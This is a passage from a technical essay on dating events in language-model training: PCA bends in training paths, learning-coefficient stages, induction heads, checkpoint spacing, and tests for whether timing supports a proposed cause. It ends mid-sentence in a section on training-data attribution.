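Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied one small language model in more detail in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. The model has two layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters, and they trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. They applied PCA to the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, whereas Olsson and colleagues used losses. They also fitted PCA to this one run, so the orthogonality of the components guarantees that the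 path turns at least once.

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using a second method that doesn't involve PCA. It relies on the local learning coefficient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the parameters. The coefficient is low when many such changes barely affect the loss, and it also serves as a measure of the model's complexity. They estimated it at many checkpoints, placed a boundary wherever its curve levelled off, and then examined what the model had learned in each stage.

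| Training steps | Change in test loss (nats) | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | The model learns bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
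| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | No significant change |

The stages overlap more than they appear to in the table. The heads that later become induction heads start reading information from first-layer heads near the beginning of the second stage, thousands of steps before they show the attention pattern of an induction head. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as level, so a difference of a few hundred steps between a boundary and a bend doesn't mean much.

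Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model. Its local learning coefficient fell between steps 400 and 900, and a noticeable bump in the loss followed. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues had no bump at the phase change, but Hoogland and colleagues' result suggests that one-layer models can also change abruptly, at a different point in training.

### Cusps, vertices and forms

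To locate bends, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the path and plotted its first three principal components two at a time, which gives three plane curves. They then looked for steps at which all three curves had a special point. They use four terms from, or based on, the geometry of curves:

- The osculating circle at a point is the circle that fits the curve best there. Its radius is the inverse of the curvature, so a tight bend has a small circle.
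- A vertex is a point where this circle fits better than usual, typically the tightest or gentlest point of a bend.
- A cusp is a point where the curve's velocity and acceleration are both zero. The curve may make a sudden turn there.
- A form is a training step together with a single point in output space. In each of the three plots, the curve must either have a cusp at that point or have a vertex whose osculating circle is centred on it.

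The parabola y = 1 − x², for example, has a vertex at its tip, (0, 1). The squared distance from the point on the curve at x = t to the point (0, ½) is t² + (½ − t²)² = ¼ + t⁴. The tip is a vertex because this expression has no terms in t, t² or t³, so the distance hardly changes near the tip. A random walk also traces a parabola on PC1 and PC2, so PCA can produce a vertex in one plot without any event in training. Hoogland and colleagues therefore attach no meaning to a feature that appears in only one of the three plots.

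They found two forms in the language model, at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, and take them as support for the stage boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. Neither falls within the stage in which induction heads develop. The first comes 1,500 steps before that stage, and 500 steps after previous-token heads, the other half of the induction circuit, begin to develop. The second comes 700 steps after the stage ends.

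Hoogland and colleagues show that, at a form, each component's score must either be momentarily flat, as it is at a turn, or equal the form's coordinate on that component. They compare three of the six scores with the coordinates and set aside those that are flat nearby. By elimination, the flat scores are PC2 and PC3 near step 7,000 and PC3 near step 17,700. The PC1 scores fit less well. They are 109 at the first form, where the coordinate is 99, and −31 at the second, where the coordinate is −21.

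#### A difficulty with the definition

The definition, applied exactly, requires much more than this condition. Let pₖ be the path's score on component k at the form and qₖ be the form's coordinate, with primes denoting rates of change.

1. A circle centred on (qᵢ, qⱼ) can touch the path in the plane of components i and j only if (pᵢ − qᵢ)pᵢ′ + (pⱼ − qⱼ)pⱼ′ = 0.
2. With three components, three such equations must hold at once. Together they make every term (pₖ − qₖ)pₖ′ zero, which is the condition above.
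3. The same argument for the next derivative gives pₖ′² + (pₖ − qₖ)pₖ″ = 0.
4. If a score equals the form's coordinate, the second term here vanishes, so pₖ′ must be zero too. If it doesn't equal the coordinate, step 2 already makes pₖ′ zero.

An exact form can therefore occur only where all three scores stop changing at once. Hoogland and colleagues report no such point in the language model, and the PC1 score appears to keep changing through both forms.

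Their appendix also gives a looser definition, which requires only a sphere that fits the path in three dimensions as closely as the circle fits at a vertex. This is too easy to satisfy, because a sphere has one more adjustable number than a circle, so almost every point on a smooth three-dimensional curve has a sphere that fits this well. They also support the forms by showing that the distance from the model's outputs to each form has a flat minimum. This distance doesn't involve smoothing, but one would expect a flat stretch around the centre of any well-fitting sphere.

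The two forms are better understood as approximate findings that mark steps near which the path bends in several components together. The formal definition adds little to that.

### Is the first form the pivot?

Hoogland and colleagues say the vertex in their first form is the pivot that Olsson and colleagues reported. They suggest that the bend looks sharp in the earlier plots and rounded in their own because Olsson and colleagues had few checkpoints. This is plausible for the larger models but less convincing for the small ones, which had some 40 to 50 checkpoints inside the window. Smoothing in the later study may also have rounded a sharper corner.

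The timing is harder to reconcile. In the plots of Olsson and colleagues, the pivot falls within the window in which in-context learning improves, but the first form comes before the stage in which Hoogland and colleagues found that improvement. This could be because Olsson and colleagues used losses and joint axes, while Hoogland and colleagues used logits and a single run, or because the two studies defined their windows by different measurements. But if the two bends are the same, the path changed direction before most of the improvement in in-context learning, at least in Hoogland and colleagues' small model.

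### The predictions behind each form

A form is a point in output space, so it assigns a value to each prediction in the sample. Hoogland and colleagues listed the predictions with the most extreme values. For the first form, the high values mostly occur where the next token starts a new word, and the low values where it continues the current one. One high-value example is "of" followed by "the", and one low-value example is "plaintiff", split into the tokens "pl", "aint" and "iff". Hoogland and colleagues interpret this form as a rule of thumb that favours short words.

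However, the first form's coordinates are 99, −5 and 14, so it lies almost entirely along PC1. The contrast between starting and continuing a word therefore mostly describes PC1, which changes over much of the run, so we can learn little from it about what was special at step 7,000. Hoogland and colleagues also note that this form is similar to PC1.

The second form has a clearer connection to induction. Its extreme values often fall where the model could predict the next token by copying from earlier in the text. In a passage about NASA's plans for Europa, for example, the last token of "Europa" is predictable from an occurrence 56 tokens earlier. The form's coordinates are −21, 33 and 30, so no single component dominates it, and its pattern of induction examples distinguishes it from PC2.

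The second bend is thus related to induction in both content and timing. However, the form is the centre of circles fitted to the path, not a checkpoint of the model. It lies some distance from the path, so its extreme values may not match what the model predicted at step 17,700.

### Comparison with a random walk

The first three principal components account for 0.56, 0.15 and 0.07 of the variance in the language model's outputs. The table compares these shares with the values for random walks, calculated from the formulas in the previous section. This comparison is not from Hoogland and colleagues, and it assumes that they centred their data, as is usual.

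| Path | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | Total of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Random walk with equal steps | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Random walk with steps that shrink to a tenth | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

The shares alone don't distinguish the language model from a random walk. PC1's share is slightly lower than in the random walks, whereas a steady drift in one direction would raise it. The model's outputs aren't necessarily moving at random, though, since learning a series of unrelated skills can give the same shares.

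Hoogland and colleagues were aware of this problem in general. They recommend treating the cosine-like curves of a random walk as the null hypothesis. They also cite the 61 per cent of variance that PC1 explains in a random walk, but in connection with a different part of the model, the positional embedding, which is the set of vectors that encode each token's position in the text. PCA of those vectors also gave cosine-like curves, but PC1 accounted for 94.2 per cent of the variance at step 6,400, far more than a random walk would give.

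They compared the training path's scores over time with those of a simulated random walk. Many of the model's components resembled the simulated waves only during some stages of training. They argue that a researcher should not dismiss the whole plot just because part of it has the shape expected of a random walk. This is reasonable, though a walk with uneven steps also gives stretched waves, so a partial mismatch with evenly spaced cosines doesn't rule out every random walk.

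The turns are a better test than the shares. In a 50,000-step random walk with evenly spaced checkpoints and steps that shrink to a tenth of their initial length, PC3 turns near steps 8,000 and 20,000. These turns are not far from the two forms, so the timing of the forms is less distinctive than it appears.

PC2, however, turns near step 13,000 in the same random walk, and the formula for unequal steps implies that PC2 always turns between the two turns of PC3, however the steps vary in length. In the language model, PC2 and PC3 both seem to turn near step 7,000. Turns that coincide suggest a real change of direction, because a sharp corner can make several scores reverse at once. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the two turns coincide, which is unclear because the step number is approximate. The evidence also comes from a single training run.

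### What the revised paper kept

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a revised and retitled version of the same paper, keeps the five stages and their boundaries but now bases the division on the local learning coefficient alone. The four steps of its method don't include PCA of the training path, and its table of stages no longer includes forms. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues don't explain the change in the introduction. In discussing related work, they cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes with methods such as PCA, and this difficulty may be part of the reason for the change.

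In the revision, Hoogland and colleagues also report that training runs with other random seeds, which change the initial parameters or the order of the data, divide into similar stages. The two forms in the language model come from the first version's single run, so the stages now have broader support than the bends that were meant to confirm them.

Repeating the PCA on larger models would require a series of saved checkpoints. Anthropic trained and owns the larger models that Olsson and colleagues studied, but outside researchers could look for an early bend in the public Pythia models without training new ones.

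## How can timing test a proposed cause?

In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the path bends during the same part of training that induction heads form. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that induction heads also appear during a sharp drop in the loss, and that researchers widely cite this coincidence as evidence that the heads underlie in-context learning in general. But coincidence is the weakest kind of evidence that timing can give, since events can happen together for many reasons.

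### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | Result that would count against the cause | What can pass without being the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence: the cause and the bend occur together | They occur at clearly different times | Any other event in the same window |
| Order: the cause begins before the bend | The bend begins first | Any earlier event, including a by-product of the real cause |
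| Absence: models in which the cause cannot occur have no bend | Those models bend anyway | Anything else those models lack |
| Shift: advancing or delaying the cause moves the bend | The cause moves but the bend stays | Anything else that the manipulation moves |

A proposed cause can pass the tests of coincidence and order without causing the bend, if something else causes both. Suppose that a change in the training schedule, such as the end of warm-up, takes effect at 2.0 billion tokens. It causes induction heads to form at 2.2 billion tokens and separately causes the path to bend at 2.4 billion. The heads would then form shortly before the bend in every run, but preventing them from forming would not remove the bend.

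The absence test can reveal a common cause of this kind. For example, the one-layer models had the same schedule as the deeper ones, but their paths didn't bend. But models without the proposed cause usually differ in other ways too. The test can also lead us to reject a real cause, because a model that cannot use one mechanism may learn another that bends the path in a similar way.

In a shift test, researchers change when the proposed cause occurs and measure how far the bend moves. Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment does this by altering the architecture so that induction heads can form sooner. Other researchers vary the number of different tasks in the training data. If the cause moves by a billion tokens and the bend moves by about the same amount, the evidence for that cause is fairly strong. If the bend moves by only a third as much, something else probably contributes.

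A shift test is harder to interpret when the manipulation changes the timing of more than one possible cause. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes in each training step, changes when induction heads form. It also cites earlier work in which batch size had a similar effect on attention to grammatical structure. If the bend moved with batch size, either change could be the cause. Several manipulations that act in different ways would be more convincing, because they are less likely to share the same side effect.

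In a PCA plot, a turn can move simply because the optimiser's steps shrink at a different rate, as the random-walk calculations showed. A researcher should therefore recalculate the random-walk baseline for each run.

### A worked case from grammar

Researchers have applied most of these tests to a different event. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Early in training, some of its attention heads abruptly begin to focus on grammatically connected words, such as an adjective and the noun it describes. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones, rises abruptly some time later. Both changes happen during a steep fall in the loss that lasts 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and their order was the same in all three runs.

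This passes the order test, but a common cause could have produced both changes in that order. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalised attention between grammatically connected words. With this penalty applied throughout training, neither abrupt change clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps, BLiMP accuracy was 67 per cent, compared with 74 per cent in normal training.

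Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. That is a little strong, since the model without the pattern did much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the same information.

With the penalty, the loss still dropped abruptly, but at around step 6,000, earlier than in normal training. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that competes with grammatical attention. A researcher who had checked only for an abrupt drop might have concluded that grammatical attention played no part in the original one. The poorer grammar could also be partly due to the competing strategy, which the penalty had helped.

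A brief penalty made grammatical attention appear earlier, while longer penalties delayed and weakened it until the abrupt change disappeared. Researchers therefore need to measure when the proposed cause occurs in each run, because they cannot infer its timing from the setting they changed.

### Onset, steepest change and completion

The order of two events can depend on how researchers date them. Onset is when a measure starts to change, the steepest point is when it changes fastest, and completion is when it levels off. The invented example below dates a slow change and a fast one in billions of tokens.

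| Event | Onset | Steepest change | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed cause | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Proposed effect | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The cause begins first, but the effect reaches its steepest point and finishes first. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues rewarded grammatical attention instead of penalising it, the model's grammar began to improve after the attention pattern began to form but before the pattern levelled off. They suggest that the pattern only needs to reach some threshold to have its effect.

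Onset is therefore the most relevant date for the order test. It is also the hardest to measure, because a change starts small and a more sensitive measure detects it earlier. Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to each curve and take the first join as the onset. Other researchers use the first checkpoint at which a measure exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues look for the greatest acceleration, using measurements a fixed distance Δ before and after each time t:

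break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose accuracy at six checkpoints is 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. With Δ equal to one checkpoint, the formula picks the third, just before the rise. If a loss goes 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 over the same checkpoints, the formula picks the fifth, where the fall has just ended. The two measures change at the same time, but the formula dates the rise by its start and the fall by its end. Reversing the sign of the loss makes the formula pick the third checkpoint for both.

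The choice of measure also affects the apparent timing. Aoyama and colleagues compared several measures of induction in the same model. Accuracy rose slightly later than the attention scores, because a prediction counts as accurate only when the correct token has the highest probability. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the correct one could rise from least likely to second most likely without changing accuracy. Measuring the cause by attention and the effect by accuracy can therefore make the cause appear to come first.

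The same mistake is easy to make with a bend, because a turn in PC2 can mark the moment when losses are falling fastest. A researcher who dates induction heads by their onset and the bend by its turn would then find that the heads came first, even if both measurements described a single change. It would be better to compare the onset of the heads with the point where the path first leaves its earlier direction, or to compare the point where the heads change fastest with the turn.

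### Steps, tokens and log time

Training time can be measured in steps, the number of updates to the parameters, or in tokens, the amount of text the model has processed. If the batch size is constant, the two are proportional within a run and give the same order of events. They can give different orders when events are compared across runs with different batch sizes.

Aoyama and colleagues measured this disagreement for induction heads. They fitted a formula to 35 models, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence:

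steps to onset = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives the following values.

| Batch size | Steps to onset | Tokens to onset |
|---|---|---|
| 16 sequences | about 2,800 | about 46 million |
| 128 sequences | about 1,300 | about 170 million |

With the larger batch, induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens. The fitted formula for their onset falls between a fixed number of steps and a fixed number of tokens, so neither the number of updates nor the amount of text seems to control the timing alone. Model size made no significant difference.

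The formula predicts onset well in the models used to fit it, but it doesn't transfer reliably to others. For the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which processed about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192, it predicts an onset at about 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues place the change at 1 billion or later. Their sequences were four times as long as any in the fit, and their training settings differed in other ways, so we can't simply use the onset from one set of models to date the bend in another.

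Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic time scale, which gives more space to the early part. This does not change the order in which measures cross a threshold or the checkpoint at which a turn or kink occurs, but it can change where a curve looks steepest. Since df/d(log t) = t × df/dt, the slope on a logarithmic scale is the ordinary slope multiplied by the time t, which makes later parts of a change look steeper.

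Switching from an ordinary to a logarithmic clock can reverse the order of two events. For example, suppose two S-shaped changes follow 1/(1 + e^(−(t − m)/w)), with time in billions of tokens. The slower one has m = 2.0 and w = 0.5, and the faster one has m = 2.1 and w = 0.1. On the ordinary clock, the slower change is steepest at 2.0 and the faster one at 2.1. On the logarithmic clock, the faster change is steepest first, at 2.11, and the slower one at 2.23.

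A useful check is to repeat the analysis with another measure of training progress. Chen and colleagues replaced training steps with the overall size of the model's weights and still found the abrupt changes. Checkpoint labels also need checking. According to Pythia Paths, a guide to the public Pythia models, checkpoints in an older release of three model sizes were labelled with twice their actual number of steps, so "step 1000" was step 500.

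### How closely can saved checkpoints date an event?

An event between two saved checkpoints could have happened anywhere in the gap, but dating it to the middle limits the error to half the gap's length. The table shows this for the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The last column gives the chance that a checkpoint falls between a cause and its effect if the cause comes 0.2 billion tokens earlier.

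| Models | Gap between checkpoints, in tokens | Checkpoints in the window | Largest dating error, in tokens | Chance of a checkpoint between the events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson's small models | about 0.05 billion | about 50 | about 0.03 billion | certain |
| Olsson's full-scale models | 2.1 billion, then 4.3 billion or more | 1 | 1.1 billion, then 2.1 billion or more | 9 per cent, then 5 per cent or less |
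| Public Pythia models | 2.1 billion | 1 | 1.0 billion | 10 per cent |

Checkpoints for the small models are 50 steps apart, and each step is about a million tokens. For all but the two largest full-scale models, the only checkpoint in the window is at about 4.3 billion tokens, and the checkpoints on either side are at 2.1 and 8.6 billion. Dates from the full-scale models are therefore accurate only to within about a factor of two.

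The Pythia checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Each step processes 2,097,152 tokens, so the window runs from about step 1,190 to step 2,380, and only the checkpoint at step 2,000 falls inside it. To show a kink there, a plot has to use steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. These span 4.2 billion tokens, so a gradual curve could look like a kink.

Pythia may be more useful for dating the onset of induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues' formula places the onset near step 390, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, which are only about 0.5 billion tokens apart. Many other public models are less useful for this. Aoyama and colleagues rejected the OLMo models because their first checkpoint after the start of training comes at 4 billion tokens, probably after the heads have formed.

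#### Retraining with denser checkpoints

Fitting a smooth curve can estimate when a change happened between two checkpoints, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Training the model again and saving it more often works better. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) provide an example in *Copying Before Suppression*, where they studied how Pythia models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", but early in training the models favour the repeated name, and their accuracy falls below chance before it recovers.

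In the released checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model, the low point is at step 2,000. One attention head that later suppresses the repeated name gives that name a weight of 0.009 at step 2,000 and 0.849 at step 3,000. Most of the change happened between these two neighbouring checkpoints, so no rule for dating events could establish their order within that interval.

For *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026), Dahiya and Blondin trained the model again and saved it every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000. The low point in this run was at step 2,850. This may not conflict with the low point at step 2,000 in the released checkpoints, which shows only that the true minimum lay between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The new run also used a different random seed, which could have moved the low point. Keeping only the checkpoints at every thousandth step of the new run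 would show how much of the difference comes from the spacing.

Dense retraining shows when events occur in the new run, but they may have occurred at different times in the old one. On held-out text, the two runs' losses differed by 0.287 at step 1,000 but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 on. The early part of training, where the bend occurs, may therefore be the hardest to reproduce exactly.

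Dahiya and Blondin trained for only 10,000 steps, though, about 7 per cent of the original 143,000. A researcher who uses such a short run to study a bend should keep the full run's learning-rate schedule, because compressing the schedule into fewer steps could move the bend.

### Why one run is not enough

If a proposed cause comes before the bend in a single run, the order could easily be chance. If each were equally likely to come first, the proposed cause would come first in all of three runs one time in eight, and in all of ten runs about one time in a thousand. But repeating the run cannot rule out that the schedule causes both, because every run has the same schedule.

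*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public set of models for this test. It covers five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and adds nine models of each size trained with different random seeds. With the originals, this gives 50 runs of 154 checkpoints each. Researchers could plot when the bend appears against when induction heads form for ten models of the same size. If the heads cause the bend, runs in which they form early should also bend early.

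This comparison works only if the dates vary between runs by more than the measurement error, and they may not. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each run into stages using statistics of its parameters. At 160 million parameters, every run left its first stage at step 2,000. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so differences of several hundred steps could have gone undetected. They warn that early transitions may be too consistent across runs to reveal a connection with circuits such as induction heads, and suggest that interventions may be necessary.

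The opposite problem appeared at 410 million parameters, where two of the ten runs had sudden spikes in the loss and finished with unusually poor results. A researcher who trained only one model might have got one of these runs and mistaken its behaviour for normal training. Even without these two runs, the end of the first stage varied widely, with a mean of 18,000 steps and a spread of 22,600.

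Each seed in PolyPythias changes both the initial parameters and the training batches. The code shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so each run sees different sequences as well as a different order. If the bend moved between runs, researchers could not tell whether the initial parameters or the batches were responsible. They would need runs that change one while keeping the other fixed.

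The two smallest sizes have a further problem. Pythia Paths reports that the published comparisons used original models trained on text with duplicates removed, while the nine new runs of each size used the standard text. Until February 2026, the original models' names did not show this difference. Researchers who repeat the comparisons should use the corrected originals.

*Detection Without Suppression* reports the below-chance dip in 15 training runs, including nine variants of the seed, data or initial parameters. The dip is therefore not peculiar to one run, even if its exact timing is uncertain.

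### Breakthroughs hidden in the average

Coincidence in timing is weaker evidence of a cause if many things change in the same window. The average loss makes such changes look rare, because many abrupt drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026; first released in 2025) presents a way to find these drops.

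They began by grouping examples whose losses changed in similar ways during training. A single prediction can depend on several skills, however, so they also divided each loss change among different directions in parameter space. For an example x and a direction b, the main part of the calculation is:

(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the parameters moved along b)

If the loss has a slope of −2 along a direction and the parameters move 0.01 along it, that direction accounts for a loss change of −0.02. Adding up these changes over training gives a loss curve for each example and direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply, added a correction for that curvature, and grouped the resulting curves.

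They first tried this on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but did not identify predictions that require carrying a one. At most 51 per cent of the predictions in any group involved carrying, compared with 97 per cent when they grouped the divided curves. More than a third of the groups from the divided curves had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, while none of the groups from the ordinary curves did.

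In a small language model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups such as commas that close a parenthetical phrase. Their divided losses dropped at various times while their ordinary losses changed smoothly. Ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

The number of hidden breakthroughs is uncertain. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded the predictions whose divided loss rose, which removed about half of them and favoured falling curves. A drop in one direction can also cancel a rise in another, leaving the prediction unchanged. They date the start of a breakthrough with the acceleration formula given earlier, but as printed that formula marks the end of a curve's fall, so some breakthroughs may have begun before the average loss flattened.

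Even so, several changes happen early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work that found several types of specialised attention head emerging in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, by Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, describes another early change, in which the loss abruptly begins to improve more slowly.

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens covers a quarter of the 10-billion-token run of Olsson and colleagues' small models, so a single event at a random time has a 25 per cent chance of falling inside it. With ten independent events, the chance that at least one falls inside is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. If the events are instead spread evenly in log time from the first checkpoint after the start, the chance of at least one falling inside is still about 75 per cent. A researcher who looks for a cause only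 after seeing the bend will therefore probably find a candidate in the window, whether or not it is related to the bend.

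## Do induction heads cause the early bend?

Induction heads probably cause at least part of the early bend in small language models, but the evidence for larger models is weaker. Most of the relevant experiments test whether the heads cause in-context learning, and their results don't necessarily show whether the heads change the direction of the path.

### How induction heads could turn the path

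A path bends when the losses start to change in different proportions. Early in training, a model mostly learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and this lowers the loss on nearly every kind of text. An induction head changes the loss only where the current token has occurred before. The loss falls if the text then repeats itself, as on "leys" in a later occurrence of "The Dursleys", and rises if the text departs from the earlier pattern, as at the first "Mrs Potter".

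In the invented example below, the three kinds of token are equally common. The middle columns show the change in loss per half-billion tokens of training, and the last column shows the total change if the heads take 2 billion tokens to form.

| Kind of token | Before the heads form | While the heads form | Total while the heads form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing earlier to copy | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
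| Text repeats itself | −0.10 | −0.30 | −1.2 |
| Text breaks the pattern | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.4 |

In this example, the training path turns by 56 degrees when the induction heads begin to form. The average loss falls at a constant rate, so a loss curve would not show the change. The example exaggerates how well an average can hide it, because in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, the average loss also fell faster for a while.

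By the same reasoning, the path should turn again once the heads have formed, because the loss on repeated tokens then falls more slowly. If the model is still learning what it was learning before, the path should turn back towards its old direction. The two bends in Hoogland and colleagues' small model fit this fairly well, since one comes soon after previous-token heads begin to form and the other soon after the stage in which induction heads develop. But both bends come from a single run, and Olsson and colleagues describe only one pivot.

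Induction heads also do more than exact copying. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a test of this in two-layer models in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood's researchers replaced an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule that attended to the first token and to exact matches. The rule recovered about 65 per cent of the loss difference made by removing the head. Letting it also match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 per cent. About a quarter of the head's effect therefore came from attention that neither rule captures, so induction heads could help to bend the path even through tokens that don't follow an exact repetition.

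### Copying that makes predictions worse

Early in training, Pythia models dip below chance at choosing the correct name, "Mary", to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". This is a better-studied case of copying that harms prediction than the "Mrs Potter" anecdote. Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to some attention heads already copying the repeated name, "John", while the head that will later suppress it barely works. At the low point, the official model with 160 million parameters gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent.

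To test the copying, they chose heads that seemed harmful on one set of prompts and measured their effect on a separate set. They replaced each chosen head's output at the final token with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. They measured the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. At the low point this difference averaged −0.75, and the replacement raised it by 0.80. In the other three models they tested, the gain was between 0.18 and 0.38. They also gave the heads information about a different name at the repeated name's first mention. The heads' output then shifted towards the substituted name, which shows that they copy a particular name and don't just favour repetition.

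To test the effect of the missing suppression, Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's parameters from the fully trained model into the low-point model. The score difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35 per cent of the way to its final value. The same procedure closed 68 per cent of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and about 40 per cent in the one-billion-parameter model.

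In this case copying makes a prediction worse at first, and then another part of the model corrects it. A plot of the score difference over training would turn even without PCA. The low points of the official 160-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models also fall within the window of the pivot, at about 4.2 billion tokens.

However, sentences of this kind are probably too rare to bend a path computed from 10,000 random tokens. Dahiya and Blondin also write about copying heads, and strict induction would give a different answer in the example. At the final "to", an induction head would match the earlier "to" in "went to the shop" and predict "the". Copying "John" requires a looser rule. The study is therefore good evidence that copying can raise some losses early in training, but weaker evidence about induction heads.

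### In-context learning is not a separate cause

The in-context learning score measures how well the model uses context. Researchers calculate both this score and the path from the model's losses, so a rise in the score is one description of how the losses changed and cannot explain why the path bends. Induction heads are a mechanism that can change the losses, but other kinds of head could do so too.

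The score is also an imperfect measure of what induction heads do, because it is a difference in loss between two positions and so excludes any improvement that both positions share. About one in ten of the tokens in the loss vector come from before the 50th position, where repetitions also occur. Induction heads could lower the losses on those tokens, and so move the path, without changing the score.

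Damaging a model can even raise its in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the attention heads that are not induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens either by ordinary means or from the context. If removing a head harms the ordinary prediction, the context can improve the prediction more. For example, if the loss rose from 3.5 to 3.9 at the 50th token and from 3.1 to 3.3 at the 500th, the score would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 even though predictions at both positions got worse.

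Models with the same score can behave quite differently. The 13-billion-parameter model predicts better than a two-layer one at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score doesn't measure.

Other research gives mixed support to the idea that induction is the main way models use context. Olsson and colleagues cite O'Connor and Andreas, who found that models make better use of a context when its words stay in order, as one would expect of induction. But when O'Connor and Andreas retrained models on altered text, keeping only the nouns sometimes lowered the loss. This is hard to explain if context helps mainly through matching sequences. Olsson and colleagues reply that the differences were small and that retraining itself introduces variation.

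### Smeared keys

To test whether induction heads produce the improvement in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily. An ordinary attention head calculates the key at each position from that position alone. In the "smeared-key" models, each head h mixes in the key from the position before:

new kⱼʰ = σ(αʰ) kⱼʰ + (1 − σ(αʰ)) kⱼ₋₁ʰ

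Here j is the position, and αʰ is a number the model learns separately for each head. The function σ converts αʰ into a proportion between 0 and 1. The first token in a text keeps its own key.

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", suppose that the query at the second "cat" scores 8 against the ordinary key for "cat" and 0 against all others, and that the head has learned a proportion of 0.1. The new key at "sat" is nine-tenths the key for "cat", so "sat" scores 7.2, while the first "cat" scores only 0.8. Attention weights grow exponentially with these scores, so the head gives "sat" about 600 times as much weight. The change affects only the keys, so the head still copies the information stored at "sat", and a single layer can do what normally takes two.

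If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should acquire it, and deeper ones might acquire it earlier than usual. If the heads are only one of several important sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results matched the predictions for induction heads as a main source of in-context learning. The one-layer smeared-key model went through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model didn't. The two-layer smeared-key model went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues also write that in-context learning came earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but they say elsewhere that they present only one-layer and two-layer versions, so the claim about larger models lacks published support.

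Each smeared-key model had an ordinary control trained on the same data and schedule, so neither can explain the difference. The one-layer model also gained in-context learning, even though it had no other layer to combine with. This counts against a broader explanation that Olsson and colleagues consider, that models improve because they learn to combine layers in general.

Smearing also lets any head respond to a pair of neighbouring tokens instead of a single one, so a one-layer model could learn better skip-trigrams. Some of the improvement might come from these.

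The experiment also doesn't show that the bend appears and moves with the induction heads, although it does show this for in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues write that the one-layer smeared-key model goes through the phase change, and elsewhere they count the bend as part of that change. But neither of the joint PCAs they describe includes the smeared-key runs.

### Training data that speeds up or delays the heads

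Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the timing of induction heads without altering the architecture. They first estimated how much each piece of training text, z, helps a particular head:

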